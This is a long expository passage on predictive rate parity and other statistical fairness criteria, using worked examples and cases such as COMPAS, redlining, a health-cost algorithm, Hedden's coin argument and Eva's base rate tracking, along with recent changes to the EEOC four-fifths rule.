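Chouldechova found approximate PPV parity at every cutoff of 4 or more, where a cutoff of 4 means scores of 5 and above count as high risk. Because the base rates differ between the groups, COMPAS could not also have had equal error rates at those cutoffs. The two sides in the dispute had measured different properties of the same data.

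Chouldechova calculates that if the false positive rates had been forced to match, with the high-risk label right 59% of the time for both Black and white defendants, the false negative rate for Black defendants would have risen from 28% to around 70%. The tool would then have missed most of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend.

Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this to 1.7 times, so longer criminal records do not fully explain the gap.

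#### Mistakes about the direction of conditioning

ProPublica later wrote that 45% of "black, higher risk defendants" were misclassified, against 23% of comparable white defendants. But those percentages are false positive rates, the shares of defendants with no new arrest who had been labelled higher risk. Among defendants labelled higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so white defendants seem to fare worse by this measure.

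In a technical reply to Northpointe, ProPublica also compared likelihood ratios, TPR/FPR, which were 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. It concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score. Its own PPVs, 59% and 63%, contradict this. Chouldechova's equation explains the discrepancy when rearranged:

PPV/(1 − PPV) = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR.

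The likelihood ratio was higher for white defendants, but their base rate was lower by enough to outweigh it.

The same reply defended the charge of bias with a regression that controlled for reoffending, prior crimes, age and gender. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. Controlling for later reoffending means comparing people with the same outcome, as equalised odds does. A score with perfect parity can fail this kind of test, as the score in the two-group example does, so the regression gives someone who already thinks parity is the right criterion little reason to accept the charge.

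#### Problems with the data

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's two-year dataset contained too many reoffenders. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffence rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction hardly affects the error rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. If the error rates stay the same, the PPV for all defendants falls from 61% to about 52%. The comparison between racial groups should still hold, provided the excess was similar for both groups.

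ProPublica's data also contain a much larger gap by gender. Among people rated high risk, 47.5% of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. This gap is a problem by Northpointe's own standard, but people largely overlooked it in the dispute over race.

### The reasons for each criterion

The case for equalised odds starts from the people who bear the errors. Chouldechova considers a hypothetical policy under which a high-risk label always brings the maximum penalty and any other label the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the groups is then

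(maximum − minimum) × (difference in false positive rates).

If the label adds 12 months, the Broward County rates imply that, among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants. Among those who were rearrested, Black defendants would serve an average of 2.4 months more. Kleinberg and colleagues put the objection in terms of what people deserve, since members of the higher-scoring group who do not reoffend have done nothing to warrant their higher scores. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a score might be unbiased for the sentencer, but "from the perspective of a criminal defendant it could be biased".

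If a high-risk label brings support instead of punishment, white defendants, rather than Black defendants, have grounds for complaint. Among those who went on to reoffend, 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants had a low-risk label, so a larger share of the white reoffenders would have missed out on help.

The argument for predictive rate parity is based on equal treatment. A judge must decide knowing the score but not the outcome, and parity lets the judge interpret a given score the same way for everyone. Equalising error rates usually requires group-specific thresholds or a lottery, so people with the same score may be treated differently. The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further and argues that even a perfectly fair predictor can have unequal error rates.

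Error rates also depend on who else is in the group. Suppose the police start arresting more low-risk members of group B, which adds 600 people with a score of 0.2 to the data, 120 of whom have the outcome. Scores and decisions stay the same for everyone already in the data. Yet group B's false positive rate drops from 0.61 to 250/890 = 0.28, and its true positive rate from 0.93 to 550/710 = 0.77, close to group A's rates of 0.32 and 0.76. The system is now much fairer by the standard of equalised odds, although the same 250 people are in jail for crimes they would not have committed.

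PPV has a similar weakness, which predictive rate parity avoids by comparing people only at the same score. But predictive rate parity does not limit how many people in each group receive a high score by mistake, which is what the defendants are complaining about.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests choosing a criterion based on how the score will be used. Equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold. This is a sensible first guess, but detention is the use on which ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed. A judge who sets a single threshold for detention needs calibrated scores just as the doctor does.

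### What the theorems leave open

The theorems do not show that a score with parity must produce unequal error rates at every threshold. Here is a score that is calibrated within both groups, although the base rates are 0.4 and 0.6:

| Score | Group A: people | Group A: with the outcome | Group B: people | Group B: with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 60 | 350 | 140 |
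| 0.6 | 350 | 210 | 150 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 400 | 360 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 600 |

With a cut-off of 0.5 for both groups, the true positive rate is 300/400 in group A and 450/600 in group B, or 0.75 in both. The false positive rate is 150/600 in group A and 100/400 in group B, or 0.25 in both. The score has predictive rate parity, and the decision satisfies equalised odds without randomisation.

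This does not contradict the results above. The PPVs differ (0.67 and 0.82), so Chouldechova's equation holds. The average scores of people with the outcome are 0.59 and 0.73, so balance fails. Separation also fails, because at a cutoff of 0.9 the true positive rates are 0.225 and 0.6. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026), Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar worked out in 2021 when such scores exist.

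The example depends on an unusual distribution of scores, with most of group A at 0.1 and 0.6 and most of group B at 0.4 and 0.9. For a more typical case, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* computed error rates for a calibrated score in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, and the gap between the groups remained at every threshold.

A designer can also shrink the gap without giving up parity, by making the score more accurate. In the equation behind the approximate theorem, the gaps in average score are proportional to the score's inaccuracy. If better information halved that inaccuracy in both groups of the two-group example, the average gap would fall from 0.139 to about 0.07. If the designer instead discarded information and gave everyone their group's base rate, the score would still be calibrated, but the gap would grow to the full 0.18. Under the theorems the gap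 can't be closed completely, but that doesn't excuse a vendor who could have narrowed it.

Another option is to accept some inequality in both PPV and error rates. Chouldechova points out that allowing even a small difference in PPV permits many more combinations of error rates, and suggests that letting PPVs differ may sometimes be the best choice. For Black defendants in Broward County to have had the same error rates as white defendants, the higher-risk label would have had to be correct about 70% of the time for them, compared with 59% for white defendants. A higher cutoff for Black defendants would have come close to this, but the label would then have had a different meaning for each group.

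Finally, the theorems take base rates as given. Penn and Patty consider settings where the penalty or reward at stake affects whether people choose to comply with a rule. In their design, an institution first uses lotteries to equalise the true and false positive rates between two groups. It then adjusts each group's stakes until both comply equally often. With equal base rates and error rates, the groups also have the same PPV and false omission rate.

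The drawback, as Penn and Patty acknowledge, is that the same decision may bring a larger fine or a smaller benefit in one group than in the other. The design also works only for outcomes that respond to incentives. A court might change how often people miss hearings by changing the penalty, but a hospital cannot equalise cancer rates that way.

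## How it differs from demographic parity

Demographic parity requires a decision rule to select the same share of every group, so P(D=1 | G=g) must not depend on g. The definition does not include the outcome, Y, so a lender can meet it regardless of how many of its borrowers repay. For scores, the corresponding condition is that S be independent of G, which Barocas and colleagues call independence. Every group then has the same distribution of scores, and any single threshold selects the same share of each group.

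### Selection rates in the two-group example

Suppose the outcome in the two-group example is repaying a loan, and each group has 1,000 applicants. A lender that approves everyone who scores at least 0.5 approves 500 applicants in group A and 800 in group B. Raising the cutoff to 0.8 reduces these numbers to 200 and 500. The lender can equalise the approval rates by using a cutoff of 0.5 for group A and 0.8 for group B, which approves half of each group.

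| | Group A, cut at 0.5 | Group B, cut at 0.5 | Group B, cut at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share approved | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Lowest chance of repayment accepted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| PPV | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| False omission rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| False positive rate | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.24 |

With separate cutoffs, the 300 members of group B who score 0.5 lose loans that equally reliable members of group A still get. If the positive decision were detention, the same cutoffs would favour group B, because the court would release members of group B while detaining equally risky members of group A.

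The hypothetical lender from earlier earns 7 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, so refusing those 300 applicants would cost it 600 in expected profit. It could instead keep approving 80% of group B and raise group A's approval rate to 80% by lending to 300 people who score 0.2. That would cost only 300, but 240 of the new borrowers would default. Both options satisfy demographic parity equally well.

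Barocas and colleagues discuss US credit scores from 2003 for 174,047 people. The distribution of scores differed strongly by race. They cite an earlier analysis in which a lender earned the most with a single threshold, less with equal error rates, and the least with equal approval rates. Such an analysis can only adjust the thresholds on an existing score, so it may overstate the cost of a constraint. A lender that retrained the score with the constraint in mind might lose less.

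### Why a score cannot meet both criteria

The proof starts from the earlier formula for a group's base rate:

P(Y=1 | G=g) = Σₛ P(S=s | G=g) × f_g(s)

A group's base rate is the sum, over all scores s, of the fraction of the group with score s times the outcome rate among those members. If the score is independent of group, that fraction is P(S=s) for every group. If the score also has predictive rate parity, the outcome rate is the shared curve c(s). Every group's base rate is then Σₛ P(S=s) × c(s), so a score can meet both criteria only if base rates are equal. Barocas and colleagues prove this from the rules of conditional independence, without assuming that Y is binary.

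The conflict with demographic parity remains even when prediction is perfect, unlike the conflict with equalised odds. A score that predicted every outcome correctly would give a 1 to 41% of group A and 59% of group B. More generally, if a score is calibrated within groups, each group's average score equals its base rate, so the two averages differ by 0.18 however accurate the score is.

Equal base rates do not guarantee demographic parity. In the earlier example with equal base rates, half of group A scores 0.2 and half scores 0.8, while everyone in group B scores 0.5. A cutoff of 0.6 selects half of group A and nobody from group B.

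A score with predictive rate parity can produce equal selection rates at one particular threshold. Suppose a calibrated score takes the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with 400, 100, 400 and 100 members of group A at those values and 100, 400, 100 and 400 members of group B. The base rates are 0.44 for A and 0.56 for B, yet a threshold of 0.5 selects 500 of the 1,000 people in each group. The PPVs at that threshold are 0.64 for A and 0.76 for B.

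Some such difference is unavoidable. A group's base rate is μ × PPV + (1 − μ) × FOR, where μ is the share selected, so if two groups have different base rates but the same μ, their PPVs, FORs or both must differ. The PPVs can still be equal if the FORs differ. In the original example, the lender could approve all 200 members of group A who score 0.8 and a random 200 of the 500 in group B who do. It would then approve 20% of each group, and 80% of the borrowers in each would repay. The false omission rates would be 0.31 and 0.54, so more than half of the refused applicants in group B would have repaid.

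Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds. A group with base rate p has a selection rate of p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If the error rates are equal, the selection rates differ by

(p_B − p_A) × (TPR − FPR).

The lottery that equalised the error rates at 0.71 and 0.29 in the two-group example therefore selects about 46% of group A and 54% of group B. *Common fairness metrics*, a guide from the open-source software project Fairlearn, mistakenly describes equalised odds as a stricter version of demographic parity. When base rates differ, a rule can satisfy both criteria only if it selects people with and without the outcome at the same rate, which makes it useless for prediction.

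### How designers enforce it

Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training often brings a score close to predictive rate parity. Demographic parity usually takes deliberate work when base rates differ. Deleting the group label rarely achieves it, because many features that are each weakly related to group can together predict it almost perfectly.

Barocas and colleagues describe three ways to achieve demographic parity. A designer can transform the features until they contain no information about group, so that any score computed from them is independent of group. By the proof above, that score cannot have predictive rate parity if base rates differ. A designer can instead add the constraint during training, which can preserve more accuracy but requires access to the data and the training process. The third approach, adjusting the decisions afterwards, works with any finished model but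 usually means openly setting different thresholds for different groups.

### The case for equal selection rates

Fairlearn gives two assumptions under which demographic parity makes sense. Either the data misrepresent the world, as when a hiring model is trained on the decisions of managers who passed over qualified women, or the data accurately describe an unjust situation. In both cases, a criterion that relies on recorded outcomes can carry the injustice into new decisions. If neither assumption holds, demographic parity may not be a useful measure of fairness, according to Fairlearn.

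Another argument for demographic parity is that all groups have an equal claim to the resource, so each should receive a proportional share. This is more plausible for something nobody has to earn, such as a place at a public summer camp, than for a loan that the borrower must repay. Barocas and colleagues add that demographic parity is also popular for a less principled reason, which is that it is often the easiest criterion to work with mathematically.

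Even when the goal is equal selection rates, the result can depend on how an auditor pools the decisions. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a larger share of men than women to its graduate programmes. Women tended to apply to more competitive departments, and only four of 85 departments showed a bias against them. An auditor can account for where people applied by comparing selection rates within each department.

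The choice of what to hold constant when comparing groups matters. An employer could discriminate by demanding an unnecessary degree that fewer members of one group have, and comparing only people with the same degree would hide this. If the risk score is held constant, any threshold applied to everyone meets the condition, because people with the same score get the same decision. The condition is only as good as the score, so it matters whether the score satisfies predictive rate parity.

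### Careful selection in one group, careless in the other

The standard objection to demographic parity is that it allows a company to hire at the same rate from two groups while choosing carefully in only one. The lender in the two-group example could do something similar by approving the 500 members of group B who score 0.8 and picking 500 members of group A at random. It would approve half of each group, but 80% of its group B borrowers would repay, compared with 41% of its group A borrowers. Careful selection would have raised group A's repayment rate to 62%. The lender's records would therefore make group A look like a much worse risk than it is.

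This can happen without malice because, as Barocas and colleagues point out, a company may know more about the group it has usually hired from, or have more data on it. They compare the problem to the "glass cliff", the tendency of struggling firms to appoint women and people of colour as chief executives and then replace them when the firm does badly.

PPV parity and equalised odds would both expose the lender's random choices. But a lender could still meet predictive rate parity with a carelessly made score, such as one that gives every member of group A the group's base rate, 0.41.

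### What an auditor has to observe

Demographic parity is the easiest of these criteria to check, because an auditor needs only the decisions and group labels. To check PPV parity in lending, the auditor must also wait to see which borrowers repay. Equalised odds also requires outcomes for refused applicants, because the true positive rate is a share of everyone who would repay, including people who never got a loan. The full outcome curves require these outcomes too, but lenders and employers often don't have them.

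With the common cutoff at 0.5, the auditor would see 310 of 500 borrowers repay in group A and 550 of 800 in group B. If none of the refused applicants would have repaid, the true positive rate is 1 in both groups. If all of them would have repaid, the rate is 310/810 = 0.38 in group A and 550/750 = 0.73 in group B. The auditor can't tell which group has the higher rate without an assumption about the refused applicants.

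This is called the selective labels problem. Mitchell and colleagues describe two common workarounds, but neither is safe. One is to fit a model to the accepted applicants and apply it to the rest, but it may predict badly for kinds of people the lender never accepted. The other is to trust past decisions and assume that everyone refused would have defaulted. In the example, this would make both true positive rates 1 and hide the difference between the real rates, 0.76 and 0.93. A lender can get better evidence by approving a small random sample of applicants below the cut, if it is willing to pay for the extra defaults.

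An auditor can observe only part of each group's outcome curve. If the score alone determines approval, the auditor can compare the groups at every score above the cutoff. But if loan officers also use their own judgement, the applicants they approve may not be typical of everyone with the same score. Suppose that half of the 300 applicants in each group who score 0.5 would repay, and officers approve 200 from each group. If they choose at random in group A, about 100 repay. If they know group B better and choose well, perhaps 130 do. The auditor would see a gap of 15 percentage points, although the score has exact predictive rate parity.

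In pretrial detention, the outcomes are missing for the people in jail instead, so an auditor can compare false omission rates but not PPVs.

The table applies each criterion to the lender. The figures under "Rules out" come from the common cutoff of 0.5, except in the last row.

| Criterion | What the auditor must observe | Allows | Rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Decisions | Choosing group B's borrowers by score and group A's at random | Approving 50% of group A and 80% of group B |
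| PPV parity | Decisions, and repayment by borrowers | Refusing many good applicants in one group only | Repayment by 62% of group A's borrowers and 69% of group B's |
| Equalised odds | Decisions, and outcomes for everyone, including refused applicants | Different chances of approval for people with the same score | Approving 76% of those who would repay in group A and 93% in group B |
| Predictive rate parity | Scores, and outcomes for everyone, including refused applicants | Any difference in approval rates | A score of 0.5 that means 40% repayment in one group and 60% in the other |

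### The four-fifths rule

US employment law has a rough test based on selection rates, from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Federal enforcers will generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 1978). If the two groups in the example were job applicants, a cutoff of 0.5 would fail this test, because one group's selection rate of 50% is 62.5% of the other's rate of 80%.

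A difference small enough to pass the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, while a larger one may not if the numbers are small or special recruiting made the applicant pool unusual. The ratio also depends on whether one compares hiring rates or rejection rates. An employer that hires 90% of one group and 75% of another passes, with a ratio of 0.83, although it rejects the second group two and a half times as often.

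Under the guidelines, an employer whose selection procedure fails the test can still defend it by validating it, for example by showing that its scores predict job performance. The test ignores outcomes such as job performance, but the defence can depend on them. Fairlearn criticises machine-learning researchers for treating a ratio above 80% as proof that a model is fair, and argues that the rule is not valid outside US federal employment law.

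The rule may soon disappear from the EEOC's regulations. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, a June 9, 2026 opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional, partly because they push employers towards decisions based on race. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out a promotion exam after white firefighters outperformed others. The Supreme Court held that the city had violated Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The opinion's detailed objections to the guidelines are to their demanding validation requirements.

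In July, OPM, the federal government's personnel office, announced the removal of references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC planned to issue a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). By October, the proposal had reached the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The four-fifths rule remains in the guidelines until a rescission takes effect. Even then, private plaintiffs could challenge a hiring practice under Title VII for its disparate impact, and employers would still have to show that the practice was related to the job.

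## Whether the criterion is enough for fairness, and whether fairness needs it

Predictive rate parity is enough for fairness if every score that has it is fair, and fairness needs it if every fair score has it. One clear counterexample would refute either claim. Much of the debate is therefore about examples, and whether the scores in them are as obviously fair or unfair as claimed.

### Scores that discard information

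In the two-group example, 500 members of group B score 0.8, and 400 of them repay their loans. Suppose the lender ignores everything it knows about individual members of group B and gives all 1,000 of them the group's base rate, 0.59, as their score. The score is still calibrated within groups, because 590 of those 1,000 people repay. But with a cutoff of 0.6, the lender now refuses everyone in group B, including the 500 people who previously scored 0.8, while still lending to the 200 members of group A who score 0.8.

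The groups no longer have any score in common, so predictive rate parity holds vacuously, as there is no score at which to compare their repayment rates. The ordering condition of DiCiccio and colleagues doesn't rule this case out, since a higher score still goes with a higher repayment rate.

A milder version works even when the groups share scores. The lender can pool the 200 members of group B who score 0.2 with 200 members who score 0.8, and give all 400 a score of 0.5. Half of them repay (40 + 160), so the score is accurate. Group B then has 700 people at 0.5 and 300 at 0.8, with the same repayment rates as group A at both scores. The cutoff at 0.6 now excludes 200 people who each had an 80% chance of repaying. Becker and colleagues treat this as a general limit of the criterion, because a designer can satisfy it while giving a group's high-risk and low-risk members the same intermediate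 score.

Discarding information costs the lender money. A lender that earns 2 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default does best with a cutoff of 0.6. If it refuses the 500 good applicants in group B, of whom 400 are expected to repay and 100 to default, it gives up 400 × 2 − 100 × 3 = 500 of an expected profit of 700. A lender that cared only about profit wouldn't do this on purpose, but a prejudiced one might accept the loss, and a careless one might never collect good data on group B.

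#### Redlining

Redlining means refusing people services such as loans or insurance because of where they live. In the segregated United States, this amounts to refusing people of a particular race (Traag and Waltman, *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, 2022). In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white people from the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated for both races, but the bank can still use them to deny loans to creditworthy Black applicants.

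In an invented example, a bank has 1,000 applicants of each race. Regardless of race, 80% of applicants repay in the North and 50% repay in the South. The bank could have used credit records to separate reliable applicants, who have a 90% chance of repaying, from the rest, who have a 10% chance.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Live in the North (score 0.8) | 800 | 200 |
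| of whom reliable | 700 | 175 |
| Live in the South (score 0.5) | 200 | 800 |
| of whom reliable | 100 | 400 |

With a cutoff of 0.6, the bank approves everyone in the North: 800 white and 200 Black applicants. If it had used the credit records instead, it would have approved 800 white and 575 Black applicants.

The neighbourhood score has exact parity, never uses race, and gives both races the same two scores. It also passes the check Chouldechova suggests, which applies the criterion among people who share other features, because reliable applicants in the South repay 90% of the time whether they are Black or white. The score would fail multicalibration if the groups checked included those reliable applicants, because their score of 0.5 is far below their repayment rate.

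In a talk abstract titled *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel concluded that calibration is generally desirable but offers "little guarantee that decisions are equitable". Goel instead proposes treating similarly risky people similarly, using the most accurate risk estimates one can produce. The neighbourhood score fails this standard because better estimates were available.

The philosophers Lazar and Stone propose a related test, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the designer could improve it without unreasonably harming predictions for the advantaged group. The coarsened score is unfair by this test if group B is disadvantaged, because the lender could restore group B's old scores without changing group A's. But an auditor who has only scores, outcomes and group labels can't apply the test,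 because the data could be the same whether the bank ignored credit records or had none.

Even a bank that uses all the information it has about applicants may put some of them at a disadvantage. The philosopher David Gray Grant points out that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. A reliable borrower in a poor neighbourhood, for example, may have no way to stand out from unreliable neighbours. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness", and a score with perfect predictive rate parity can still be very unfair in this way.

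### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

A score can also make full use of the data but predict the wrong thing. In the best-known case, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial tool that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019). The tool calculated risk scores from insurance claims, without using race, and the hospital in the study automatically considered anyone above the 97th percentile for the programme.

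The tool was meant to find patients with the greatest medical needs, but it predicted future cost. Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with both cost and illness for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At a given score, Black and white patients later cost about the same, so the tool had approximate predictive rate parity for cost. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

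The two findings are consistent because Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly due to worse access to care. Accurate cost predictions can therefore understate Black patients' need relative to white patients'. For example, if a health system spends $1,000 per condition on white patients and $800 on Black patients, an accurate prediction of $4,000 describes a white patient with four conditions or a Black patient with five.

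Removing the disparity in illness at each score would have raised the Black share of patients automatically considered for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The same problem affects yes-or-no outcomes. Let Y\* be the event of interest, such as a new crime, and Y the recorded one, such as a new arrest. If the police detect a share d of group g's crimes and never arrest anyone wrongly, then

P(Y=1 | S=s, G=g) = d × P(Y\*=1 | S=s, G=g).

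Suppose that 30% of people with a certain score are rearrested in each group, but the police detect half of group A's crimes and three quarters of group B's. The true reoffending rates are then 60% in group A and 40% in group B. The score overstates group B's risk relative to group A's, even though it satisfies parity when measured by arrests.

Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the tool's manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. This version reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score by 84%. New York regulators asked UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the tool, to show that it was not discriminatory. The problem has persisted beyond that product. In the KFF podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (June 2026), Obermeyer discussed how much progress the industry had made since the study.

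This case is less damaging to the criterion than redlining is. When the outcome is illness instead of cost, the tool violates predictive rate parity, which is how the researchers exposed the bias. An auditor with better outcome data can therefore use the criterion to find a biased label, but no improvement in outcome data would reveal what the redlining bank ignored.

### Hedden's argument from coins

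The most discussed argument about whether fairness needs the criterion comes from *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021). In its example, each person gets a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The predictor uses the number on each person's coin as the score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

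The argument has four steps:

1. If a perfectly fair predictor can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion.
2. The coin predictor is perfectly fair. It ignores the rooms, uses only the relevant fact, and no other predictor could be expected to do as well.
3. With a suitable assignment of coins, it violates ten common statistical criteria at once, even when the rooms have equal base rates.
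4. Fairness therefore requires none of those ten.

For the third step, Hedden puts 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125 in room A. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

| Quantity that should be equal | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
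| Average score of people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| PPV | 9/12 | 6/10 |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 7/8 | 6/10 |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Overall error rate | 4/20 | 8/20 |
| Share predicted to get heads | 12/20 | 10/20 |
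| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 12/10 | 10/10 |

The rates differ because room A's coins are mostly clear cases and room B's are all close calls. This is the infra-marginality problem again.

Hedden argues that one could attach prizes and penalties to the coin-flip predictions without being unfair to anyone because of their room. This is a reply to the objection that the predictor is only trivially fair because nothing is at stake in guessing coin flips. The argument also works without coins. If we assign borrowers to two rooms at random, the error rates of any well-calibrated predictor of loan defaults may differ between the rooms, but it would be odd to call the predictor unfair to people because of their room.

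#### What the argument shows about calibration

Calibration within groups survives the example, and it could hardly do otherwise. Each score is the person's true chance by construction, so no assignment of coins to rooms can break calibration. Predictive rate parity survives for the same reason. (In the version with numbers it survives vacuously, since the rooms share no scores.)

Passing one test does not show that a criterion is necessary for fairness. Other conditions pass the same test, including the condition that each person's score must equal their true chance of the predicted outcome. No real score for loans or reoffending comes close to meeting that condition, and few people would say that fairness requires it.

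Hedden claims only that no criterion "except perhaps" calibration within groups is necessary for fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy overstates this position by presenting Hedden as arguing that calibration within groups is necessary. Hedden supports calibration in one paragraph, arguing that if it failed, the same score would be different evidence about people in different groups, which "seems to amount to" treating them differently because of their group.

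In a footnote to that paragraph, Hedden narrows the claim further. He suggests that fairness may motivate only equal outcome rates across groups at each score, and that the requirement for those rates to match the score is about accuracy. So if the paragraph supports any fairness requirement, it supports predictive rate parity.

### Replies to the coin argument

Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi accept that the coin predictor is fair but deny that we can learn much from it about predicting people (summarised in Hertweck 2023, *People are not coins*). They argue that a coin's label is information about that coin, whereas a reoffending score usually comes from data on other people who resemble the defendant. They think this kind of prediction may have to meet fairness criteria that predictions about the coins do not.

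Hedden's loan-default version partly answers these objections, because its predictor also learns from other people. But it still assigns people to groups at random, so group membership cannot have shaped anyone's features or behaviour. Hedden acknowledges that race and gender do shape both, but insists that the example need not be realistic, because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a criterion is necessary for fairness.

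That is correct for a claim about all groups. But a defender of equalised odds could make a narrower claim, for example that fairness requires equal error rates between groups when one of them has suffered systematic injustice. The example of two randomly filled rooms does not refute this narrower claim. Lazar and Stone argue similarly that some reasons to care about unequal performance can depend on a particular history and would not apply in every possible world.

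Hellman (2020, *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*) separates what a score gives us reason to believe from what we should do about it. Predictive parity concerns belief. Hellman assesses action by looking at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, because setting a threshold means deciding how bad each mistake is, and a court should weigh the mistakes the same way for each race. Hellman treats unequal ratios only as a sign of possible unfairness, since base rates also affect them. The coin example supports this caution, because room A has three false positives for each false negative and room B has one, although the base rates are equal and the predictor weighs the mistakes the same way in both rooms.

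*Fairness in machine learning* (Long 2020), which opposes equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, gives a stronger argument for parity. Long compares a miscalibrated score to a decision rule with inappropriate thresholds. Suppose a score of 0.5 means a 40% chance of reoffending in group A and 60% in group B. A judge who detains everyone at 0.5 or above detains members of group A at a 40% risk but members of group B only at 60%, without intending any difference. This gives members of group A a specific complaint, which the phrase "different evidence" does not. But the argument applies only to decisions, and only to scores near the threshold. Long also thinks thresholds should differ when mistakes harm one group more, as bail may harm poor defendants, so parity and a common threshold would not be enough to settle whether the decisions are fair.

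### Eva's drivers and base rate tracking

To show that fairness does not need predictive rate parity, a critic has to find a fair score that lacks it. Benjamin Eva offered one in *Algorithmic fairness and base rate tracking* (2022), in which an insurer scores drivers from four equally large groups by credit rating alone.

| Driver | Accident rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
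| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

Among drivers scored at 5%, old drivers have fewer accidents than young drivers, and among those scored at 10%, they have more. Parity therefore fails at both scores. Eva still judges the algorithm fair to both age groups because the errors cancel out and favor neither group overall.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, doubts that many people share this intuition. An old driver with good credit gets the same score as a riskier young driver, and will find little comfort in the fact that old drivers with bad credit are scored as less risky than they are. Hu also thinks the score is unfair to young drivers, because it separates them by credit rating although credit is unrelated to their accident rate. A real insurer would have other data that predicted young drivers'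 accidents, which readers can easily forget when they see only the bare table. The example is therefore too open to dispute to refute the criterion.

Eva's preferred criterion, base rate tracking, requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates:

average score in B − average score in A = base rate of B − base rate of A.

The drivers pass base rate tracking, because each age group has an average score of 7.5% and an accident rate of 3.75%. Eva (2024) argues in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* that an algorithm should treat groups differently when they differ, but only as much as they differ. Women reoffend less than men, for instance, so Eva would find it unfair to predict similar rates for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that fairness sometimes means ignoring real differences. Airports,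 for example, screen everyone's bags even though passengers do not all pose the same risk.

*An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that calibration within groups implies base rate tracking, because each group's average score then equals its base rate. Predictive rate parity, which Eva calls "weak calibration", does not imply base rate tracking. If the scores in the two-group example are relabelled from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, parity still holds. But the groups' average scores are now 0.47 and 0.53, so they differ by only 0.06, while the base rates differ by 0.18.

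Relabelling a score without changing anyone's rank can change whether it satisfies base rate tracking, even though a decision-maker who moves the threshold to match will make the same decisions. The criterion therefore makes little sense for a scale such as the PSA's. It can also give different answers depending on whether one compares differences or ratios. Stewart and colleagues give an example of two groups with average scores of 5/6 and 1/2 and base rates of 2/3 and 1/3. The groups differ by 1/3 in both average score and base rate, but the first group's average score is 1.25 times its base rate and the second group's is 1.5 times.

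Base rate tracking is no better than parity at detecting coarsened scores. Giving everyone in group B a score of 0.59 satisfies it, and so does assigning group B's scores at random with that average. But in real data it can detect something that parity does not. In *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Crespo and colleagues (2023) describe COMPAS as satisfying weak calibration and present four ways to measure its departure from base rate tracking.

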